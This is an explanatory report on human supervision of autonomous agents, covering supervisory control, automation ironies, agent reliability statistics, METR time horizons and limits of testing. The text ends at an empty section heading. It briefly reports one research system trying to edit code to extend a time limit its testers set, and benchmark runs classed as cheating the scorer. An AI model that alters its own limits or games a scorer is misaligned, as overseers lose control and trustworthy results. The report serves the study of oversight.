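# Supervising autonomous agents whose execution is assumed reliable: human-factors and reliability limits

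## What supervising an autonomous agent involves

An autonomous agent is software or a robot that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Its supervisor is the person who sets the goal, watches or reviews the work, and may intervene. Pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, and control-room staff supervise refineries and power stations. Many software developers now supervise coding agents, which use large language models to read a codebase, edit files and run commands.

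A developer might ask such an agent to move a web service to a new database. The developer writes a page of instructions, starts the agent and turns to other work. For an hour the agent reads code, writes and runs a migration script, rewrites it after errors and runs the tests. The developer comes back, sees that the tests pass, skims a summary and accepts the change. If the script dropped a few hundred customer records that no test covers, neither the test results nor the summary would show the loss.

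Some people let an agent run and review its work at the end. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer says, "The only thing that matters is the end." The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and has finished code changes ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Runs of even an hour were still unusual at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. The length of these longest runs had nearly doubled in three months.

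### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a person directs a machine that closes its own moment-to-moment control loop. The machine senses the effect of one action and adjusts the next, as a thermostat does. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, reserved the strict sense for such machines. Their broader sense also included computers that turn a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. Supervising a coding agent that runs tests and rewrites its code in response meets the strict definition. So does their much simpler example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and reverses the automatic doors.

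The term comes from an analogy with human supervisors, who give general directions to their subordinates. The subordinates turn these into detailed actions and report back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded from this that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything going on in the system, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning is deciding what the machine should do and within what limits. Teaching, called "instructing" in the 1984 report, is turning the plan into commands the machine can carry out. Monitoring is watching it run and making small adjustments. Intervening is interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, start another or take over by hand. Learning is using the experience to plan better next time. The supervisor monitors and adjusts most often,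 intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and applies what was learned to a new plan least often. A version published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening.

The teaching and learning steps of the cycle looked different in a study of coding agents. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. Teaching had mostly disappeared as a separate opening step, because a plan in ordinary language already serves as the instruction. Developers instead taught by correcting the agent after something had gone wrong. Some of what used to be learned by the developer was now kept in files that guide the agent on the next job.

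The larger change concerns monitoring. Developers described a waiting stage, when they do something else while the agent runs (one mentioned YouTube), and a separate review stage once it has finished. Park and colleagues then marked 366 passages on reviewing and 73 on monitoring in a sample of 30 Reddit threads about coding agents, though these counts are a poor measure of the time spent on each. The 19 developers had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which should have biased them towards it, but they departed from it anyway.

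### Deciding what to do and deciding how

Planning decisions set the goal, the general approach and what counts as finished, while execution decisions set how each step is done, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A language model classified the decisions from transcripts, so the percentages are rough, though the gap between them is wide.

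Supervisors also object to an agent's strategy much more often than to its individual actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes and 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most single actions are routine and should be approved, but part of the difference is probably due to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many have proved harmless.

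In practice, the two kinds of decision overlap. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that the user of an agent delegates both the work of following a procedure and the discretion to choose it. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran over a time limit its testers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit was a decision about what was allowed, but the system tried to change it as a detail of execution.

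A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described a less obvious problem, in which an agent makes an important technical choice in one part of a project and hours later makes a different one elsewhere. Someone who means to delegate only the execution also delegates some strategic decisions, and may not know which ones.

### Approving, intervening and reviewing

A supervisor can require the agent to stop for approval before every command or file change. This can catch a bad action before it takes effect, but the supervisor has to be there the whole time. A supervisor can also intervene by exception, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. This causes fewer interruptions but depends on someone watching. Reviewing the work afterwards takes the least attention during the run, but it comes too late for anything the agent cannot undo.

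Researchers often rank such set-ups by level of automation. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in 1978. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based on the user's role, which ranges from operator to observer. A level describes who does what, but not how often the machine fails or whether anyone would notice.

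Developers mix these forms and add work of their own before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work:

- **A priori control**: setting limits in advance. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- **Co-planning**: drafting the plan together with the agent and cutting the task into small pieces that are easy to test.
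- **Real-time monitoring**: following the agent's actions and reasoning as it works. The developers rarely did this.
- **Post hoc review**: checking and correcting the result. This was the work they talked about most.

The depth of review varied widely. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing how the code worked. Another let the agent work unchecked on prototypes. Developers between these extremes used shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. None of these shortcuts would reveal the lost customer records in the database example.

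Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the authors did. The participants mostly delegated small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is why so few of them monitored, since a short task ends before monitoring it becomes worthwhile. If so, people should monitor longer tasks more. But some of the developers whom Park and colleagues quote said that a good enough plan let them leave agents alone for days.

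Usage records show that Claude Code users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found in February 2026 that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a single change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to monitoring and stepping in when needed.

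That is plausible, but the interruption figures support it less than they appear to. Users who have switched off approvals can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if vigilance stayed the same. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed. Most important, the data omit failures that should have prompted an interruption but did not.

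Approving each action is ceasing to be the norm. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows or blocks actions, and the user hears about a block only if the agent cannot find another way forward.

### Three claims inside one assumption

Checking only the result makes sense if execution is reliable, but supervisors act on how reliable the system seems. Sheridan and Hennessy made this point about trust in 1984, citing a study in which relative novices handed a task to a computer despite ready evidence that they did it better and faster themselves.

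The assumption of reliable execution also contains three separate claims. Failures are rare. When a failure happens, the supervisor learns of it while there is still time to act. Having learned of it, the supervisor can put it right. An agent's measured success rate on test tasks bears only on whether failures are rare. The other two claims are about the person, the tools and the task, and a simple relation ties all three together:

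*unrecovered failure rate = failure rate × (1 − P(noticed in time) × P(recovered once noticed))*

The share of failures that supervision corrects is the probability that the supervisor notices a failure in time multiplied by the probability that they then recover from it. In an invented example, an agent fails on 1 task in 1,000, and its supervisor notices 40% of the failures in time and recovers from 80% of those. Supervision then corrects 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of failures and leaves 0.68 per 1,000 tasks. That is probably a smaller reduction than most people have in mind when they say that a human checks the work.

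With the same numbers, perfect noticing would prevent more failures than perfect recovery. Perfect noticing with recovery at 80% would leave 0.2 failures per 1,000, compared with 0.6 for perfect recovery with noticing at 40%.

The developers' habits act on different parts of the relation. Deny lists and careful plans lower the failure rate, monitoring and review raise the chance of noticing a failure, and backups and version control raise the chance of recovering from it. Coding agents have an advantage in recovery, as Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But somebody still has to find the fault and reverse it, preferably before other work builds on it. Passi and Singh similarly criticize products that offer users a pause button and call it oversight, because users who cannot tell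 what the agent has done cannot know when to press it.

The relation is only an accounting tool. It counts all failures equally, although losing a database does far more harm than giving a function a clumsy name. It also leaves out the harm a supervisor does by stopping an agent that was right. Finally, the average detection rate can hide a kind of failure that the supervisor never notices. The rate is 40% if the supervisor notices all 40 failures in 100 that crash the program but none of the other 60, which are silent failures (no error message, no alarm, no failed check).

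### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic argument that the terms of this relation are not independent, which makes it harder to use. She argued that successful automation makes failures harder to notice and harder to repair. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. In her account, designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are poor at monitoring, and automation takes away the practice they need to take over.

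Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm, and someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a plant uses a computer because it can make decisions faster and take more factors into account than a person can, no person can check those decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so operators may not see the trend until it is out of control.

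She argued that the skill needed to take over fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

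Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. It concerns processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, whereas a finished code change stays the same while someone reviews it. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so her points about speed apply more strongly to a robotaxi or a drone than to a code review. Her points about knowledge apply to both kinds of work. One developer who wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they first spent quite a bit of time understanding the code because the agent had written it.

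*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, objects to the field's habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's own remedies would work without that variation. Bainbridge had already noticed part of this when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

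If Bainbridge is right, supervisors become less likely to notice failures as failures become rarer. In another invented example, an agent improves from 1 failure in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000, while the share of failures its supervisor notices falls from 40% to 10%. The supervisor still recovers 80% of the failures they notice, so the share of all failures recovered falls from 32% to 8%. Unrecovered failures nevertheless fall from 0.68 to 0.092 per 1,000 tasks, a large gain even with a much worse supervisor. But organisations tend to give a better agent more to do. With ten times as many tasks, there would be 0.92 unrecovered failures in the time that used to produce 0.68. An organisation that let the agent work on riskier systems because a person was watching would be relying on a supervisor who recovers only 8% of failures.

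## How reliable an agent's execution is and what testing can show

The failure rates in the examples so far are invented. To measure a real one, an evaluator must first decide what counts as a trial. Reliability per step is the chance that a single action, such as a file edit or a command, comes out right, while reliability per task is the chance that the whole job comes out right. Engineers usually give a failure rate per hour for machines that run continuously, such as aircraft and power stations.

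### How steps multiply

Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *s*. The task then succeeds with probability *sⁿ*. With *s* = 0.999, an agent completes 99% of 10-step tasks, 90% of 100-step tasks and only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Someone who watches this agent take a few dozen steps will probably see no mistakes, even though it fails most 1,000-step tasks. To complete 99% of those, it could make at most about one error per 100,000 steps.

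The error rate per hour also depends on speed. At 500 steps an hour (an invented figure), the same agent would make an error about every two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the research nonprofit METR, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that fails as often per task as a person will therefore usually fail more often per hour.

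Real agents can succeed more often than the product of their per-step success rates predicts, because they correct some of their own errors. If the agent above repaired nine errors in ten, its effective success rate per step would be 0.9999, and it would complete 90% of 1,000-step tasks instead of 37%. But an agent can repair only the errors it detects, and it detects a crash or a failed test far more easily than a plausible wrong number. Better self-correction should therefore reduce the number of failures but increase the share that are silent. The supervisor would then be less likely to notice a given failure, even if they worked exactly as before.

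Errors also cluster. Suppose half of an agent's 1,000-step tasks are familiar, with a success rate of 0.9999 per step, and half are unfamiliar, with a rate of 0.9981. The average is still 0.999, but the agent completes about 90% of the familiar tasks and 15% of the unfamiliar ones, or 53% overall. Multiplying the average rate over 1,000 steps gives 37%, which is too low overall and far too high for the unfamiliar tasks. In the extreme case, an agent that has misunderstood the instruction can carry out every later step correctly and still fail.

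### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

Steps are hard to compare between agents, so METR measures tasks by how long they take a person. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and used the geometric mean of the successful times as its length. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours.

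The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. This is the step product again, with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

*success = 2^(−t/h)*

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the length the agent completes half the time. The horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

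The longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *p* is *t* = *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), where *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For an illustrative agent with *h* = 24 hours, the limit is 24 × 0.322 = 7.7 hours at 80% success and 24 × 0.0145 = 0.35 hours, or about 21 minutes, at 99%. Each additional nine in the required success rate divides the limit by about ten. Someone who can accept at most one failure in a thousand should therefore trust this agent unchecked for only about two minutes of work, even though its 50% horizon is a full day.

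### How well the curves fit

Ord found that his one-parameter, constant-hazard curve matched METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. But the published horizons already suggested a problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where a constant hazard predicts 19. The gap was wider for GPT-5. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, where a constant hazard predicts 44.

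In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a re-analysis that used the Weibull distribution. This distribution, a standard tool of survival analysis, adds a parameter *k*, so the formula becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). The hazard is constant when *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Every model in the data had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37.

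The change matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. The table applies both formulas to the illustrative agent with a 24-hour horizon.

| Required success | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 75 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 1.6 seconds |

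The last row should not be taken literally, since hardly any real task is 1.6 seconds long. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time can differ by a factor of 20. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain. That seems right, because all these curves are shaped by tasks that agents both complete and fail fairly often, and their values beyond that range are extrapolations.

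METR's results also do not show that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs, because METR compares short tasks with long ones and does not track the hazard within a run. As Ord pointed out in his first paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling average hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task, because the agent fails the hard ones early and mostly easy ones remain. METR's records show such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

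The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, and let difficulty vary freely with human time. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, the success rate of an agent with a 15-minute horizon would fall from 91% to 25% between those two times. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all twelve scores they used. Most of the improvement was for older systems, whose horizons fall within or near the 2-to-30-minute range.

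The time horizons of the newest agents are hard to measure because the test suite has too few long tasks. METR marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate of progress was much more robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant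 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Scoring can matter even more than the choice of curve. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated suspect runs. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An attempt that satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task is a silent failure, which is recorded as a failure only if a further check catches it.

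METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when the scoring is holistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses data from the company's own research staff, shows that agents' success varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

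Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. He inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Still, a supervisor who relies on a benchmark horizon for their own projects could easily be off by a factor of ten.

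### Consistency across repeated runs

An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, or it can always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Researchers tell these two agents apart by running each task *k* times and comparing pass@k, the share of tasks the agent completes at least once, with pass^k, the share it completes every time. With five runs, the first agent scores almost 100% on pass@5 and 59% on pass^5, while the second scores 90% on both.

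In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each model five times on each task. Where the model allowed it, they turned off deliberate randomness, so the remaining variation came from things like rounding differences and server load. They scored each task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

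Outcome consistency was modest for every model, including the newest. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

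Most models coped well when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates than that of earlier models. But a supervisor who wants to review only the doubtful results also needs that confidence to distinguish the tasks a model got right from those it got wrong. On GAIA, recent models' confidence did this no better than that of earlier models, and for some of the newest it did worse.

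Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, and about one set in six was mixed. METR's curve would predict about 60% agreement if runs were independent. But the curve uses only a task's human time, and tasks of equal length differ in ways that make the same agent succeed or fail on them repeatedly. Runs can therefore agree more often than the curve predicts and still disagree too often to rely on.

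Consistent failures are easier for a supervisor to manage than erratic ones, provided they are visible, because after a few attempts the supervisor learns which tasks to keep away from the agent. When failures are erratic, past success on a task is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again, so every result needs the same scrutiny. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Their evidence covers two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, and they chose to weight the three properties equally. A different weighting might show faster progress.

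### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed *n* tasks without a failure. If its true failure probability is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 100 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and it takes 300 such tasks to show that the rate is below 1%. If one of the *n* trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

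The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble future work and that every failure is detected. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent because they tend to succeed or fail together, so attempting 50 tasks six times each gives much less information than attempting 300 different tasks. If the supervisor notices only 40% of failures, as in the earlier example, a record of *n* tasks with no observed failures shows only that the true failure rate is below about 7.5/*n*.

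Measuring high reliability also requires nearly perfect tests. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they would need many more tasks, all very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

### The limits of demonstrating ultra-high reliability

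Safety-critical industries aim for much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand copies.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and they rejected two ways around it. The first is to use reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but confirming the extrapolation at such low rates takes just as much testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours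 and their failures are independent, they would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish that independence at these rates, since shared causes may make the programs fail together.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees a system run for *t* hours without failure, the chance that it survives another *x* hours is *t*/(*t* + *x*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To be 99% sure of the next ten hours, the observer needs 990 hours without failure. Anyone who claims ultra-high reliability after a feasible amount of testing must therefore have believed in it strongly beforehand,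 and must justify that belief.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which cars as safe as human drivers would cause roughly 96 deaths.

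### Replies to the testing argument

These authors claimed that testing alone cannot show that a system is ultra-reliable, not that such systems cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence counts, such as a simple design, a careful development process or a good record with similar products, but doubted that it could justify a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

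Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed later, makes the dependence on prior evidence explicit. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that a component has no fault that could cause a certain failure, the worst assumption about the remaining 10% is a failure rate just low enough for the component to have survived the test. Even so, after *n* hours without that failure, the chance of it in the next hour is at most about 0.04/*n*, compared with about 1/*n* for an observer with no prior view. Forty million such hours would then support a bound of one in a billion per hour, while the observer with no prior view would need a billion hours.

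That greatly reduces the hours needed, and a big fleet could collect them. But the reduction depends on 90% confidence that the system has no relevant fault, which the failure-free hours do not establish. An assessor might defend that confidence for a short program that blocks forbidden commands, but nobody could defend it for a general coding agent that fails a known share of its tasks.

Formal verification avoids statistics by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. For a small, well-specified component, this can be stronger evidence than any feasible test. The proof does not protect against a wrong specification, faulty hardware or mistaken assumptions about the program's environment. For an agent, the hardest part is writing the specification. Engineers can prove that a sandbox never lets the agent write outside one folder, but nobody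 has a formal definition of "move this service to the new database without losing anything that matters". In the report's opening example, trying to prove that the migration preserved every record would have revealed the loss, but someone would have had to think of requiring that proof.

Fleet operators have answered Kalra and Paddock more directly, by driving the miles. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles with no human driver, and it was then adding about 2 million a week. A commercial service can routinely cover distances that looked absurd for a test programme. Driving the miles is feasible partly because the human benchmark is lenient by aviation standards: at 25 miles an hour, one death per 92 million miles is one in about 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the rate in the aviation target.

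This evidence is available only after the public has shared the road with the cars, so it cannot justify releasing them. Meanwhile, operators can start in easier conditions and track events more common than deaths, such as injuries and crashes. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on those measures. Using injury or crash rates to estimate deaths assumes that the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is the same for software as for people, which may be false if the software fails in unusual ways. Someone also has to decide whether it counts as a failure when another driver hits a stationary driverless car.

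### When the earlier record stops applying

These calculations all assume that the record comes from one unchanging system. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, those tasks support a failure rate below about 0.1%. If the developer then replaces the underlying model and the agent completes another 100 tasks without a failure, those 100 tasks support only a rate below about 3% for the new version. Pooling the two records brings the limit back to about 0.1%, but this assumes that the update introduced no new failures, which is what the supervisor wanted to find out.

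The old record is still evidence about the developer's methods, and most of it still applies after a small, well-understood change to one component. The same can't be assumed for a newly trained language model, because its behaviour can shift on tasks that nobody meant to affect. Rerunning old tests shows whether the agent can still do the familiar tasks, but it cannot reveal kinds of failure that the tests were not designed to detect.

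Changing what the agent is used for has the same effect, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the 3,000 clean tasks were all small bug fixes, and the team now also lets the agent do database migrations, which make up 5% of its work and fail 10% of the time. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's results vary much more than this between checking training runs and writing inference code. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit that the record seemed to establish. The record was accurate, but it included no migrations.

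Even when the model and the kind of task stay the same, the agent's environment changes as databases migrate, interfaces adopt new formats and colleagues word their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating evaluations over time, since reliability can otherwise degrade unnoticed.

Frequent releases limit how much evidence anyone can collect about a model. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A developer who gave an agent 20 tasks every day for that long would finish with about 1,500. Even if the developer managed to check them all and found no failures, the results would only rule out failure rates above 0.2%, and by then a newer model would have replaced the one tested.

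## When the agent does what the supervisor did not expect

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail its supervisor if the two differ about the goal, the agent's state, or its authority. Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to clean up old customer records. They differ about the goal if the supervisor wants the records archived but the agent deletes them. They differ about the agent's state if the supervisor thinks it is connected to a test database when it is connected to the live one. They differ about its authority if the supervisor assumes that it has to ask before deleting anything, but no software enforces that.

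These failures tend to develop in the same order. The supervisor gives an incomplete instruction, and the agent fills the gap without telling anyone. Then the agent's state changes without the supervisor seeing it, perhaps because a connection drops and resumes with different settings. The agent acts correctly for its new state, and the supervisor finds out from the consequences. Some cases skip a step, but late discovery is usually what makes them harmful.

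### Automation surprises

Aviation researchers described this pattern in the 1980s and 1990s, after airlines began buying aircraft with flight management systems, computers that can fly a whole programmed route. These systems have many modes, and the same input can have different effects in each. A pilot makes a mode error by giving an instruction that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something its supervisor did not expect, or does not do something they did expect.

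*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) summarises this research, including a 1997 chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. Crews generally discover the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, when it flies past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediately preceding command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A coding agent on an hour-long run is designed to act without new commands, and few of its users could predict its behaviour in an unusual case.

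In the early 1990s the two researchers tested how well pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft professionally and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while six were finishing their training for it. The researchers built the flight around situations that had confused pilots in their earlier surveys and observations, and questioned the pilots during quiet stretches.

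Most of the pilots handled routine jobs, such as changing the route, easily. They did much worse on unusual ones. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left that step out, and one of the four who included it did not know why it mattered. When the researchers asked how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, seven pilots did not know how, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots entered a new target at least once and forgot to switch on the mode that would use it.

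The experiment shows that people can operate a machine competently for a thousand hours without learning how it behaves in rare cases, since routine work never tests that knowledge. The figures do not show how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. The researchers had picked known weak spots, and for the abandoned take-off the pilots described what they would do instead of doing it.

In Sarter and Woods (2000), *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, pilots flew complete simulated missions on the more advanced Airbus A320, and mode errors and surprises still occurred. There also seemed to be more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all when the system did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suspected that the aircraft's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its functions were responsible.

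According to Woods and Sarter, most such misunderstandings in airline service are harmless because crews notice and correct them or because nothing else goes wrong at the same time. A few have contributed to accidents.

### The Air Inter accident

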